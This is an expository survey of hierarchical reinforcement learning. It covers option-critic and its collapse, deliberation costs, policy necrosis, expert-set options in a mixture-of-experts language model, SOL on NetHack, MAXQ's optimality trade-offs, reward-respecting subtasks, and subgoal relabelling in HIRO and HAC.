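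Bacon and colleagues tested option-critic in the four-room grid and moved the goal after 1,000 episodes. On average over 350 runs, option-critic learned its first options about as quickly as two flat agents learned the task, and it recovered faster than they did after the goal moved. Its options were more likely to stop near doorways, although Bacon and colleagues had not set doorways as subgoals. In Seaquest, an agent with two options used one mainly for going up and the other for going down.

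These patterns look like subgoals, but no subgoal reward maintains them. An option rewarded for reaching a doorway would keep earning that reward even if the doorway became useless for the task, whereas option-critic trains an option to stop there only as long as stopping is good for the task return.

### Why do options collapse?

Options trained this way can collapse, leaving an agent that behaves like a non-hierarchical one. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes two forms of this collapse. In one, every option shrinks to a single action, so the agent switches options at every step. In the other, one option never stops and takes over the whole task.

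The task reward doesn't prevent this, because a flat policy can earn the highest possible return in the kind of task these theorems cover. An agent can earn that return with one option that has the right policy, with eight options that each handle part of the task, or by choosing a new option at every step. Maximizing return therefore doesn't favor options that last for several steps and behave differently from one another.

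The update to the stopping rule pushes options to become shorter. If the agent always picks the best option when it chooses again, continuing the current option can never be worth more than choosing again. The bracketed term is then zero or negative, so each update raises the stopping probability or leaves it unchanged. Even a small benefit from switching raises it, so an option worth 4.9 becomes more likely to stop if another is worth 5.

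Bacon and colleagues saw their options shrink on Atari games and countered this by adding 0.01 to the bracket. Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, give this margin a justification. Choosing an option takes computation, while following one is cheap, so they charge the agent a deliberation cost η each time it switches. The update becomes

update to β = −∇β(s′, o) × [Q(s′, o) − V(s′) + η]

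With the values 4 and 5 and a deliberation cost of 2, the bracket is 4 − 5 + 2 = 1, and stopping becomes less likely. Switching is now worthwhile only if the alternative is better by more than 2.

Longer options spread the cost η over more steps. If an option continues with probability κ after each step, Harb and colleagues put its average cost per step at (1 − γκ)η, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and η = 2, this average is 2 for an option that always stops after one step and about 0.22 for one that continues with probability 0.9.

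In their Atari experiments, the stopping probability quickly rose to 100 per cent without a deliberation cost. With a cost, the agent playing Amidar, a game set on a grid of paths, kept the same option for long stretches and switched at intersections. A cost of 0.02 raised the final score from 512 to 880 on Amidar and from 2,625 to 20,100 on Hero. But the results depended heavily on how the cost was set. With a cost of 0.03, the Hero score was only 13,490, and in a variant that also counted later switching costs, a cost of 0.005 reduced it to 0.

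The cost makes options last longer by adding to the objective a term that isn't part of the task. In the example, the agent stays with an option worth 4 when it could have had 5. Staying is reasonable if switching really uses up resources, but the cost doesn't give the option anything particular to achieve. It also doesn't prevent one option from taking over the whole task, and a high enough cost could make this more likely.

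### What do extra options contribute?

Option-critic agents tend to do better with more options, but Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, concluded from tests in the four-room grid that this is not evidence that lasting behaviours help the agents solve the task. They trained agents with 350 random seeds, froze what each had learned and calculated how many steps it would need to reach the goal, up to a limit of 1,000. In the version below, each step gave the agent a reward of −1, and the figures are averages over five levels of randomness in its movements.

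| Number of options | Learned stopping rule | Forced to choose again at every step | Forced to choose again, with random actions during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 962.5 | 963.2 | 36.5 |
| 2 | 821.4 | 822.3 | 45.2 |
| 4 | 377.2 | 384.4 | 55.1 |
| 8 | 117.4 | 122.5 | 85.0 |

When Liu and Jing added options, an agent that had to choose again at every step improved almost exactly as much as one with a learned stopping rule. The first agent can't benefit from options that last several steps, so the improvement must have another source.

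Liu and Jing also prove that a stopping rule trained only on the task return cannot reliably improve performance. If it uses the same values as a manager that always picks the best option, it stops at every step and changes nothing. If the manager also explores, the rule can block that exploration. Suppose a bad option always pays 0.5 and a good one pays 1 three-quarters of the time and 0 otherwise. With probability 1/16, the good option pays 0 on both of its first two tries. The manager may propose it again, but the stopping rule compares 0.5 with 0 and keeps the bad option running forever. An agent that has to choose again at every step eventually retries the good option.

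Their claim that the learned rule contributes nothing is somewhat too strong for the original version of the task, where the only reward is at the goal. Learned stopping had a real effect there, reducing the number of steps late in training by 12 to 24 per cent with two options and increasing it by 11 to 37 per cent with eight.

#### Policy necrosis

The last column of the table points to the main problem, which Liu and Jing call policy necrosis. An option is necrotic in a state if its policy has settled on an action that no optimal policy would take there. The option then almost never tries other actions in that state, so it can't learn that the action was a mistake.

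Option-critic's original settings make this easy, because they greatly magnify small differences in estimated value. Suppose an option starts with four equally likely actions and tries one that seems better than average by 0.032. After a single update, the probability of that action is above 99.9 per cent. Early in training the value estimates are mostly uninformed, so which action the option settles on is close to arbitrary.

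To check whether a lack of exploration was the cause, Liu and Jing trained agents on the original task for 500 episodes, copied them and continued training both copies. One copy took a random action 10 per cent of the time, and the other carried on as before. They tested both without random actions inside the options. With a single option, the copy that had explored needed 55.4 steps on average and the other needed 306.7, and exploration helped with all 350 seeds. With eight options, exploration made the result slightly worse, at 60.4 steps compared with 56.4.

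Extra options had masked the problem by making it less likely that every option would fail in the same state. In one of the more random versions of the grid, a typical option was necrotic in about 59 per cent of states, whether the agent had one option or eight. With eight options, however, the share of states in which every option was necrotic fell from 59 to 4 per cent, and the expected number of steps fell from about 960 to 221. Even so, the manager of the agent with eight options preferred a necrotic one in 43 per cent of states when a usable one was available.

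Once exploration had fixed the options, adding more of them made the agent perform worse (last column of the table). Liu and Jing attribute this to spreading the same amount of training over more policies and giving the manager more options to distinguish. The options in this experiment were closer to redundant copies than to policies with different functions.

The test for necrosis requires knowing the optimal actions, which is practical only in small problems. But Liu and Jing found that the same remedy, taking random actions during training, also worked in continuous versions of the grid, where neural networks replaced the tables. It cut the steps needed by an agent with one option from about 970 to 300 or fewer. The explanation may not extend to the Atari results, since Bacon and colleagues had already penalised option policies there for becoming too deterministic. Liu and Jing also leave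 open whether stopping rules with a deliberation cost can help, because their proofs cover only rules trained on the task return.

### Options without subgoals in a language model

In some systems, switching between options has a practical drawback that the designer doesn't have to invent. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Shen and Henderson, 2026) applies option-critic to a language model made up partly of many smaller networks, called experts. For each token, which is a word or part of a word, the model uses only a few experts in each layer. If the experts don't all fit in the graphics processor's memory, the computer has to load them when they're needed, which slows the model down. Shen and Henderson found that three openly available models changed which experts they used at almost every token.

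Shen and Henderson treat a set of permitted experts as an option. Each layer of the model gpt-oss-20b has 32 experts, four of which are active at a time. They added a small controller to each layer, which keeps a set of 16 experts available and decides at every token whether to replace that set. The model's action is the next token, and the reward is higher the more probability the original model assigns to that token relative to the modified one, so the modified model learns to imitate the original. Its experts and controllers all learn from this reward, and the deliberation cost penalizes switching.

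| | Original model | Cost 0.02 | Cost 0.03 | Cost 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on mathematics problems (MATH) | 71.5% | 64.0% | 58.5% | 55.0% |
| Accuracy on general knowledge (MMLU) | 79.5% | 72.5% | 67.5% | 63.0% |
| Accuracy on general knowledge in several languages (MMMLU) | 67.5% | 59.5% | 56.5% | 49.5% |
| Tokens at which the set of 16 changes, on MATH | 58.6% | 4.1% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

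With the lowest switching penalty, the model kept about nine-tenths of its accuracy while switching far less often. Permanently keeping the 16 most frequently used experts gave only 53.5 per cent accuracy on the mathematics problems. Keeping 16 experts in memory instead of 32 would use about 37 per cent less graphics memory. With a set of eight experts, accuracy on the mathematics problems fell to 27.5 per cent even with the lowest penalty. Each test had only 200 questions, and Shen and Henderson trained each version once, so small differences between settings may be due to chance.

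None of these options has a subgoal. A set of experts limits which parts of the model can contribute to the next token, but it doesn't specify a state to reach. The options are useful because loading experts is slow, so the deliberation cost here represents part of what the designers actually want.

### Options with rewards of their own in NetHack

In *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2025) return to options with separate rewards and test them on a much larger scale. Their system, SOL, processes about 43,000 steps of experience per second, compared with 75 for the version of option-critic they measured. This speed let them train agents for 30 billion steps on NetHack, a dungeon game that requires fighting, exploring and managing supplies over tens of thousands of moves.

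SOL's manager learns from the game score. One of its two options also gets a reward for increasing the score, while the other gets a reward for gaining health. The manager chooses an option and picks the number of steps to run it from a list of powers of two.

Each option learns as if it would keep running indefinitely. When the manager switches to another option, the program estimates the reward the first option would have earned by continuing, and uses that estimate for the rest of its return. The health option therefore gets no credit for points the agent later scores as a result of healing. Option-critic would count those points towards the value of healing.

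Henaff and colleagues compared SOL with three other agents:

- a flat agent that learned from the score
- a flat agent that learned from a weighted sum of score and health
- a hierarchical agent whose options and manager all learned from the score

All three reached similar scores. SOL did better, and its score still seemed to be rising after 30 billion steps.

The flat agent was also trained with both rewards, so SOL's advantage didn't come just from the health reward. Henaff and colleagues suggest that a constant reward for health discourages an agent from fighting and exploring, both of which can lower its health. In SOL, the health reward affects only what the health option learns, and the manager can use that option when it helps the score.

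This is easier to see in a simpler task, where the agent has to defeat a horde of zombies too large to fight all at once, so it needs to retreat to a temple from time to time to heal. Healing takes dozens of steps and earns no points until the agent returns to the fight. The other agents levelled off at about five kills, while SOL kept improving. In another task, the agent has to collect as much gold as possible before leaving by the stairs at the last moment. SOL came close to the best possible score of 28, while the others scored between 20 and 23.

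In these experiments, the designers chose option rewards that suited the tasks. Henaff and colleagues also tried a version of SOL that didn't require knowing which rewards would suit a task. One option received the task reward, and the others were rewarded for reaching states from which a classifier could easily tell which option was running. On the zombie and gold tasks, this version learned more slowly than the original SOL but reached similar final scores. The manager could still use the extra options, even though they were rewarded for being different from one another whether or not that helped with the task.

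Henaff and colleagues tested only one hierarchy trained solely on the task reward, on NetHack, and left out option-critic itself because it would have taken too long to train, so the comparison doesn't show that such hierarchies must fail. But the result fits what happened in the four-room grid. If all options share the task reward, none can earn a reward for reaching a useless subgoal, but little in their training pushes them toward distinct subgoals. SOL's health option has a distinct subgoal because its reward doesn't depend on the score. For the same reason, it will keep healing when the agent should be fighting, unless the manager switches to the other option.

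## When does reaching a subgoal perfectly harm the task?

SOL's health option does harm only if the manager leaves it running too long. But a subgoal can also reduce the agent's task reward when the manager sets it at the right moment and the worker reaches it as well as possible. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, Dietterich (2008, usually cited as 2000) explained how this happens and argued that designers should often accept the loss.

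### Subtasks in MAXQ

MAXQ is Dietterich's method for splitting a task into subtasks, which can contain smaller subtasks. The designer specifies three things for each one:

- a stopping condition, which divides the states into those where the subtask continues and those where it ends
- a set of actions, which can be single steps or smaller subtasks
- a subgoal reward, which the worker receives when the subtask stops and which depends on the state it stops in

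A MAXQ worker learns from the task reward at every step and the subgoal reward at the end, so it has more information about the task than Dayan and Hinton's sub-managers did. In his experiments, Dietterich usually set the subgoal reward to 0 for stopping in a goal state and to a large negative number, such as −100, for stopping anywhere else.

His running example is a taxi on a 5-by-5 grid that has to pick up a passenger at one of four marked places and deliver them to another. The reward is -1 for each action and 20 for a delivery. The top-level task uses the subtasks Get and Put, which both use Navigate to drive the taxi to a marked place.

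The value of choosing action or subtask a within subtask i has two parts:

Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

V(a, s) is the task reward the agent expects while a runs, and C(i, s, a) is the task reward it expects after a finishes and before i ends. Suppose the taxi needs one move to reach the passenger, one action to pick them up, seven moves to reach the destination and one action to drop them off. For the top-level task, Get is worth 10 in total, with −2 from its own two actions and 20 − 8 = 12 from the eight actions that follow. Get's own calculation leaves out the 12 because it only counts reward received before Get ends.

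MAXQ's learning algorithm, MAXQ-Q, keeps two versions of C. The worker chooses actions using a version that includes its subgoal reward, and the manager estimates the subtask's value using one that includes only task reward. With a single version, a worker's reward of 1 for fetching a useless key would make the key look valuable to the manager too. Dietterich writes that subgoal rewards would "contaminate" the values. With two versions, the manager can learn how much task reward the worker's behaviour earns, though it can't necessarily change that behaviour.

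### Two standards of optimality

A hierarchical agent's policy is hierarchically optimal if it earns the most task reward that the hierarchy allows. It is recursively optimal if each subtask's policy is the best for that subtask, given the policies of the subtasks below it. Dietterich proved that MAXQ-Q converges to a recursively optimal policy if the agent keeps trying every action and its corrections shrink at a suitable rate. Such a policy can earn much less than a hierarchically optimal one, which can earn less than the best flat policy if the hierarchy rules that policy out.

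Dietterich accepts the weaker standard because it lets the agent learn each subtask without considering what the subtask is for. The taxi can learn once how to drive to a marked place and use this skill both to fetch passengers and to deliver them. While fetching a passenger, it can also ignore the passenger's destination.

Ignoring such details makes a large difference in practice. If every subtask tracks the full state, MAXQ has to store 14,000 values for the taxi problem, while flat Q-learning needs only 3,000. In a goal-reaching task that Dietterich took from Leslie Kaelbling, MAXQ-Q learned about three times as fast as flat Q-learning when its subtasks could ignore irrelevant details, and much more slowly than it when they couldn't. But the flat agent eventually reached the goal in about one step fewer on average, even when the MAXQ agent reconsidered its subtasks at every step.

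### A room with two doors

Dietterich illustrates the gap between the two standards with a two-room maze. A robot starts in the left room, has to reach a goal in the right room, and receives a reward of -1 for each move. The subtask Exit ends when the robot leaves the left room through either an upper or a lower door, and the subgoal reward is 0 at both doors. A second subtask then takes the robot to the goal.

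The exit value of a door is the task reward the agent can still earn from there. The goal is two moves from the upper door and six from the lower, so their exit values are −2 and −6. Suppose the robot starts five moves from the upper door and three from the lower.

| Door | Reward during Exit | Exit value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | −5 | −2 | −7 |
| Lower | −3 | −6 | −9 |

The worker compares −5 with −3 and takes the lower door. It has carried out its subtask perfectly, and the rest of the agent then follows the shortest path to the goal, but the total reward is −9 when −7 was possible. More training won't help, because the worker already maximizes its own reward. The manager can't help either, because it can order the robot to leave the room but not to use a particular door.

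The worker makes this mistake wherever the lower door is nearer by less than four moves, the difference between the exit values. If it is nearer by more than four, it is also the better choice for the task. In a maze like this, a single run of a subtask can't lose more than the difference between the best and worst exit values, since the worker chooses a worse exit only if it is no farther away. The loss is zero if all exits are equally good or there is only one. Dietterich says earlier researchers missed the problem because each of their subtasks could end in only one state. The taxi's Get subtask is safe for the same reason, since it always ends with the passenger in the taxi at the pick-up point.

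A careless stopping condition can do more damage. Dietterich also used a maze of hallways and intersections designed by Ron Parr, with a subtask for following a hallway to the next intersection. He had to require the robot to reach a different intersection from the one where it started. Otherwise, the worker would learn to step back into the intersection it had just left, because that was the easiest way to finish. Other careless stopping conditions can send the robot in the two-room maze back and forth between the rooms forever.

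### Telling the worker what each exit is worth

The designer can fix the problem in the two-room maze by setting the doors' subgoal rewards to −2 and −6. The worker then compares −7 with −9 and takes the upper door. In general, if the subgoal rewards equal the correct exit values and every single-step action is available within the subtask, a recursively optimal policy is also hierarchically optimal.

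With a subgoal reward of 0 at both doors, the worker learns only to leave the room, through either door. Using the exit values instead makes the reward at each door reflect how useful that door is for reaching the goal.

But a designer who knows the exit values has already solved much of the task. In 1995, Dean and Lin proposed starting with guesses, solving all the subtasks, using the solution to improve the guesses, and repeating. According to Dietterich, they proved that this leads to a hierarchically optimal policy, but repeatedly solving the subtasks isn't always faster than solving the original problem without a hierarchy. He suggests updating the subgoal rewards during learning instead. Each time a subtask stops, the program would move the subgoal reward for the state where it stopped towards the manager's current estimate of that state's value.

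Exit values also make a subtask harder to reuse. If the goal moves to the bottom of the right room, the lower door becomes the better one, so the policy of a worker that uses exit values has to depend on where the goal is. A worker with a subgoal reward of 0 at both doors behaves the same way wherever the goal is. Its policy isn't optimal for either position, but the agent can use it for both. Dietterich describes the stopping condition and subgoal reward as a barrier that keeps information about the wider task out of the subtask. This barrier makes the subtask reusable, but it also makes the worker choose the wrong door.

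One compromise is to give the manager more choices. Dietterich suggests defining a few copies of a subtask that differ only in their subgoal rewards and letting the agent learn which copy works best. In the maze, one copy could favour the upper door and another the lower. Neither copy would need the goal's location, because the manager would use it to choose between them. This approach becomes less practical when there are hundreds of possible exits instead of two.

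Marthi, Russell and Andre (2012), in *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition*, look for a more compact way to represent exit values, which can take a lot of memory because they depend on all the rewards that come after the subtask. In their design, the parent subtask passes its child a value function over the states in which the child can stop, and the child uses it to choose actions. The child often needs to consider only the features of the exit state that affect the parent's value and that the child can change. For example, whether a robot is carrying a parcel may affect the parent's value, but a subtask that can't change this can ignore it when choosing a door.

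### Rewards on the way to the subgoal

The worker in the two-room maze ignores the value of the place where it stops, but it counts the penalty for each move. A worker that learns the shortest path to a subgoal also ignores any task rewards and penalties along the way. Correcting one of these faults doesn't correct the other.

| What the worker learns from | Rewards on the way | Value of the state where it stops |
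|---|---|---|
| Shortest path to a subgoal | Ignored | Ignored |
| MAXQ with the same subgoal reward at every exit | Counted | Ignored |
| MAXQ with exit values as subgoal rewards | Counted | Counted |
| Option-critic | Counted | Counted |
| Reward-respecting subtask | Counted | Counted, with a bonus for the subgoal |

Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, propose the last of these designs. An option for a reward-respecting subtask maximises

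R(1) + γR(2) + … + γᴷ⁻¹R(K) + γᴷ⁻¹z(S(K))

K is the number of steps until the option stops, the R terms are ordinary task rewards, and z is the stopping value. In most states, z is the agent's current estimate of how much task reward it can earn from there. For the subgoal state, the designer replaces this estimate with a higher number, called the bonus weight. If the subgoal is a hallway that the agent values at 0.2 and the bonus weight is 1, stopping there earns a bonus of 0.8.

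The bonus gives the option its own goal. Without it, the subtask would be nearly the same as the main task, and solving it would probably add nothing new. Option-critic has no such bonus, which helps explain why its options can collapse.

#### A field of penalties

Sutton and colleagues first tested the idea in a grid with two rooms joined by a hallway. The agent starts in one room and receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the other. A field lies between the start and the hallway, and the agent receives a reward of -1 for every step in it. The best route avoids the field and, with a discount factor of 0.99, has a return of about 0.84.

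The experiment compared two options for reaching the hallway. The shortest-path option goes straight through the field, and the reward-respecting option goes around it. The agent then planned with a learned model of its actions and options, improving its value estimates by calculating where each choice would lead.

Planning eventually found the best policy in every case. Compared with using single actions alone, it was much faster with the reward-respecting option and slower with the shortest-path option. The shortest-path option may slow planning because it adds a calculation to every update, or because the agent spends time evaluating a route through the penalty field that is rarely part of a good plan.

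The results also depend on the bonus weight.

| Bonus weight for the hallway | Learned route from the start | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Around the field | Fastest at first, slower later |
| 1 | Around the field | Fast |
| 10 | Somewhere between the two routes | Still faster than with the shortest-path option |
| 100 | Straight through the field | About as slow as with the shortest-path option |

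A large bonus leads the option through the penalties because discounting makes the bonus worth more when the option reaches the hallway sooner. With a bonus weight of 100, arriving in 11 steps instead of 12 adds about 0.9 to the option's return, which is nearly the size of the penalty for a step through the field. With a bonus weight of 1, it adds only about 0.009. The return includes every penalty in both cases, but with a large enough bonus, the gain from arriving sooner outweighs them.

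Even with a bonus weight of 1, the option doesn't always help with the task. If it starts in the right room near the hallway, it goes back to the hallway, even though the goal is in the room it is leaving. If it starts closer to the goal, it goes to the goal. The option's behavior depends on both the task rewards and the bonus for reaching the hallway, so the manager has to avoid choosing it where the bonus would draw it away from the goal.

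#### Four kinds of options compared

Sutton and colleagues then used a four-room grid with unreliable moves, like the one in the original work on options, and added a penalty field. They compared their options with three alternatives:

- shortest-path options for reaching the four hallways
- eigenoptions, which follow directions derived from the way the environment's states are connected and ignore the task reward
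- options learned by option-critic

Planning was fastest with the reward-respecting options, followed by shortest-path options, eigenoptions and option-critic's options. Planning with only single actions started more slowly than planning with eigenoptions but finished slightly ahead of every other method.

Sutton and colleagues warn that this final lead may not mean much, because they plotted the agent's estimate of its return rather than the return it earned. Some estimates were higher than the best possible return. The paper also reports actual returns, but these are noisier and make the differences harder to see. The comparison counts only planning calculations, not the experience needed to learn the options and their models.

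Option-critic came last, which is surprising because its options learn only from the task reward. Its agents learned nearly optimal routes to the goal, but they learned accurate values only for the states they usually passed through. The planner drew states from the whole grid, and in many of them some of the options behaved almost at random. The experiment therefore shows that these options were poorly suited to this kind of planning, not that option-critic performs badly on the task.

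### When can a hierarchy guarantee good performance?

A worker can ignore the task without causing any loss if the manager's goals are precise enough. *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Gu and colleagues, 2018) calculates how precise they need to be. In the paper, the manager's goals are points in a compressed description of the state. The loss is the largest gap, over all starting states, between the best return the agent could earn if the manager could choose any behaviour and the best it can earn when the manager can only send goals.

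In the simplest case, the manager sends a new goal at every step. Suppose that for each action in each state, there is a goal that makes the worker produce nearly the same next-state probabilities, so that no event's probability differs by more than ε. Then

loss ≤ 2γR_max ε / (1 − γ)²

where R_max is the size of the largest reward. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the limit is 19,800ε. Returns in such a task lie between −100 and 100, so no agent could lose more than 200. The theorem is therefore informative only if ε is below about 0.01. Nachum and colleagues prove a similar result for goals that last several steps.

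In Dietterich's maze, a manager that can send the robot to either door meets this kind of condition better than one that can only tell it to leave the room. The worker's reward doesn't need to include the task reward, but it does need a small change if the agent learns the compressed description. Nachum and colleagues add terms to the usual distance-based reward to train the worker to produce a particular spread of outcomes around the goal, so the theorem doesn't cover a worker that simply gets as close as possible. The theorem also requires a limit on the worst error, but their training method reduces the average error over recorded experience, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to the trained agent.

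#### Combining reuse with exit values

In a restricted class called linearly solvable problems, an agent can reuse subtasks and take exit values into account without relearning. The agent in such a problem chooses the probabilities of its next states directly and is penalised for departing from some default behaviour, such as wandering at random. *Hierarchical Linearly-Solvable Markov Decision Problems* (Jonsson and Gómez, 2016) describes a hierarchy for these problems that clearly outperformed earlier learning methods on the taxi task and on controlling an automated vehicle. But its manager chose among subtasks that had their own policies, which could prevent the agent from finding the best overall policy.

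Infante, Jonsson and Gómez (2022), in *Globally Optimal Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Linearly-Solvable Markov Decision Processes*, avoid this by using subtasks to calculate values instead of to choose actions. They replace each value v with z = exp(v/λ), where λ sets the cost of departing from the default behaviour. In this form, the value of a state inside a room is a weighted sum over the room's exits:

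z(s) = z(exit 1) × z₁(s) + z(exit 2) × z₂(s) + …

Each base value, such as z₁(s), comes from a version of the subtask in which only the corresponding exit is open. The agent can learn the base values once and then only needs to recalculate the sum when the exit values change.

Suppose λ is 1 and the upper and lower doors are worth −2 and −6, as in Dietterich's maze. Their z values are about 0.135 and 0.0025. If a cell has base values of 0.02 for the upper door and 0.10 for the lower (numbers chosen for illustration), multiplying each by its door's z value and adding gives 0.0027 + 0.00025, and the upper door contributes more than nine-tenths of the sum. If the goal moves and the doors swap values, the sum becomes 0.00005 + 0.0135, and almost all of it comes from the lower door. The base values haven't changed, so the agent can reuse them wherever the goal is.

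Infante and colleagues show that, under what they call mild assumptions, their method converges to the values of the best possible policy, not just the best one the hierarchy allows. The method can also save memory when rooms are alike. In a grid of 100 identical rooms with 25 cells each, the agent stores 486 values for 2,500 states. Rooms of different shapes would need their own base values. The guarantee depends on the special form of the problem. The finished agent derives its actions from the combined values, so it has no worker with its own policy and subgoal.

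#### Setting limits on how each worker leaves

In *Realizable Abstractions*, Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti (2025) prove a guarantee for more general problems while keeping separate workers. The designer divides the states into blocks, such as rooms, and gives the manager a simplified model of how the agent can move between them. For each of the manager's choices, the model specifies how much reward the agent should collect in the current block and how likely it should be to exit into each neighbouring block, with later exits counting for less.

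The worker then maximises the task reward it collects within the block, but only among policies that meet the required exit probabilities. It can't save a few moves by leaving through the wrong exit if this would violate a requirement. If every worker comes close to what the model specifies,

loss ≤ α/(1 − γ)² + βN/[(1 − γ)²(1 − γ′)]

Here α is the largest shortfall in reward (rescaled to lie between 0 and 1), β is the largest shortfall in exit probability, N is the number of blocks, and γ′ is the discount factor in the manager's model. The loss is relative to the return the model predicts. To guarantee that the agent is also close to the best possible policy, the model must be optimistic, meaning it predicts at least as much as any option could achieve.

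The workers need no information about the rest of the task beyond these requirements, and the total number of states doesn't appear in the formula. But the guarantee depends on a suitable division into blocks. In one of the paper's examples, the agent can enter a room at two places, 11 steps and 21 steps from the same exit. With a discount factor of 0.95, the discounted probability of leaving by that exit is 0.57 from the nearer entrance and 0.34 from the farther one. If the model specifies 0.6 for both, a worker that starts at the farther entrance falls far short. The right room in Dietterich's maze has the same problem because the robot enters it either two or six moves from the goal. A designer could deal with this by splitting the room into smaller blocks.

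Cipollone and colleagues also present a learning algorithm, RARL, which trains the workers and lowers the model's reward estimates when they are too high. The number of samples it needs grows only polynomially. An earlier algorithm by Wen and colleagues (2020) needed values for the exits in advance, which designers are unlikely to know. RARL doesn't need these values, but it can't correct a poor division into blocks.

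The paper also proves that the manager can plan over a shorter horizon than a flat agent only if the agent moves between blocks infrequently and rewards are sparse. If a worker can collect the maximum reward at every step, the manager has to look as far ahead as a flat agent would.

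## Why do manager and worker pull against each other while both are learning?

Dietterich's robot takes the wrong door even after every level has learned perfectly. Another problem arises while the levels are still learning, because the manager has to choose subgoals for a worker whose behavior keeps changing.

### Values that go out of date

The manager estimates a subgoal's value from the results of the worker's past attempts to reach it. Suppose reaching a subgoal leads to a task reward of 10 and missing it leads to nothing. An untrained worker succeeds one time in ten, so the manager learns to value the subgoal at 1. After more training, the worker succeeds nine times in ten, and the subgoal is worth 9. But many agents learn from a replay buffer, a store of past experience that is reused for training, and the attempts in the buffer may still average 1. Adding 100 recent attempts to 900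 early ones raises the average to only 1.8.

This can also slow the worker's learning. If a different subgoal reliably earns 2, the manager will choose it more often, and the worker will get little practice at the subgoal that could earn 9.

The manager's commands have different results as the worker changes, a problem researchers call non-stationarity. A flat agent in a stable environment doesn't have this problem, because a step north has the same effect throughout training. Levy, Platt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight*, trace it to two causes. Training changes the worker's policy, and the worker also takes random actions to explore, so it sometimes misses subgoals it could have reached. Srivastava and Jerath add that the worker's goals change too, because the manager keeps changing the subgoals it sets. *Exploiting Local Dynamics Regularity for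 Reusable Skills in Offline Hierarchical RL* (2026) still describes non-stationarity as a core challenge for hierarchies that learn all their levels together.

The simplest remedy is to discard old experience and learn only from what the current worker does. Earlier systems such as FuN did this, but it requires far more experience, which is hard to collect on a real robot.

### HIRO rewrites the old orders

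*Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018) introduced HIRO, which keeps the old experience but changes the subgoals recorded in it. The manager issues a subgoal, in the form of a displacement, every c steps, and the program stores it with the worker's actions, the states it passed through and the task reward it collected. Before the manager learns from this record, the program looks for a replacement subgoal that would make the current worker take the same actions.

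It considers ten candidates: the original subgoal, the displacement that actually resulted, and eight random ones close to that displacement. Each gets a score:

score(g) = −½ × [|a(t) − μ(s(t), g(t))|² + … + |a(t+c−1) − μ(s(t+c−1), g(t+c−1))|²]

Here a(t) is the recorded action and μ(s, g) is the action the current worker would take in state s under subgoal g. The displacement g(t) shrinks as the agent approaches its destination, which stays the same.

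Suppose the manager ordered 5 metres east, but the untrained worker wandered 2 metres north and earned a task reward of 3. The first recorded action was 0.2. The current worker would choose 0.9 if ordered east and 0.3 if ordered north, so the squared differences from the recorded action are 0.49 and 0.01. If the other steps give similar results, the program replaces east with north, and the manager learns that ordering north earns a reward of 3.

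Nachum and colleagues tested HIRO on a simulated four-legged robot. In Ant Maze, the robot has to get round a U-shaped corridor. In Ant Push, a movable block will obstruct the route if the robot walks straight ahead, so it has to go round the block and push it aside. In Ant Fall, it has to push a block into a chasm and cross on top of it. Averaged over ten runs, the best policies that HIRO found within 10 million steps succeeded in 99 per cent of attempts at Ant Maze, 92 per cent at Ant Push and 66 per cent at Ant Fall. A version with FuN's main features never succeeded, although Nachum and colleagues had to approximate FuN because its code wasn't available.

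Nachum and colleagues' tests of HIRO variants give more evidence about the moving target. Without relabelling, the agent still did quite well on the easier tasks but clearly worse on Ant Push and Ant Fall. In another variant, the worker practised on random subgoals for 2 million steps and then stopped learning, so the manager had a fixed worker. This hurt performance on the harder navigation tasks, where the robot needs different movements at different stages, which a frozen worker can't learn. But it helped considerably on Ant Gather, a more uniform task of collecting apples and avoiding bombs. They infer that their relabelling correction is "still not perfect". Some of the gain may have come from the frozen worker no longer taking random actions.

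*Hierarchical Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient for Autonomous Maze Navigation of Mobile Robots* (2025) applies the same kind of relabelling to mobile robots.

### Hierarchical Actor-Critic assumes a perfect worker

Levy and colleagues developed Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC) independently of HIRO. Its manager learns as if the worker were already perfect. If the manager sets A as the subgoal and the worker ends up at B after c steps, the program records B as the subgoal instead. A perfect worker given B would have reached it, so this record stays valid however much the real worker changes.

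The methods treat the robot that went north instead of east quite differently.

| Method | Order the manager learns about | Result attached to it |
|---|---|---|
| Dayan and Hinton's maze | None | None |
| Replay without correction | 5 metres east | Task reward of 3 |
| HIRO | Whichever candidate best explains the worker's steps | Task reward of 3 |
| HAC | 2 metres north | Arrival at that place |

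HAC's manager receives a reward of −1 for each subgoal that doesn't complete the task and 0 for one that does. It can't use rewards collected on the way to a subgoal, because nobody knows which route a perfect worker would have taken.

Rewriting every subgoal in this way creates a new problem. The manager learns only about places that the worker has reached within c steps, so nothing corrects its estimates for more distant subgoals. If one of those estimates happens to be high, the manager may choose that subgoal, and the worker may behave erratically because it has never trained on one so far away.

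HAC therefore tests some subgoals. During a test, the worker follows its current policy without random actions, and if it misses the subgoal, the manager receives a penalty of −c. The example below shows the effect of testing when c = 5, supposing the ordinary records give a reachable subgoal a value of −2.

| Subgoal | Value the manager learns |
|---|---|
| More than five steps away, even for a perfect worker | −5 |
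| Within five steps, and the current worker reaches it | About −2 |
| Within five steps, but the current worker misses it | −2.6, if a fifth of the records are penalties |

In the last case the penalty lowers the value only a little, because tests are much rarer than ordinary records. The manager therefore still sets subgoals the worker has not mastered, but it slightly prefers those the worker can already reach. Agents without these tests did much worse, as did agents whose manager was penalized for every miss, including misses during exploration.

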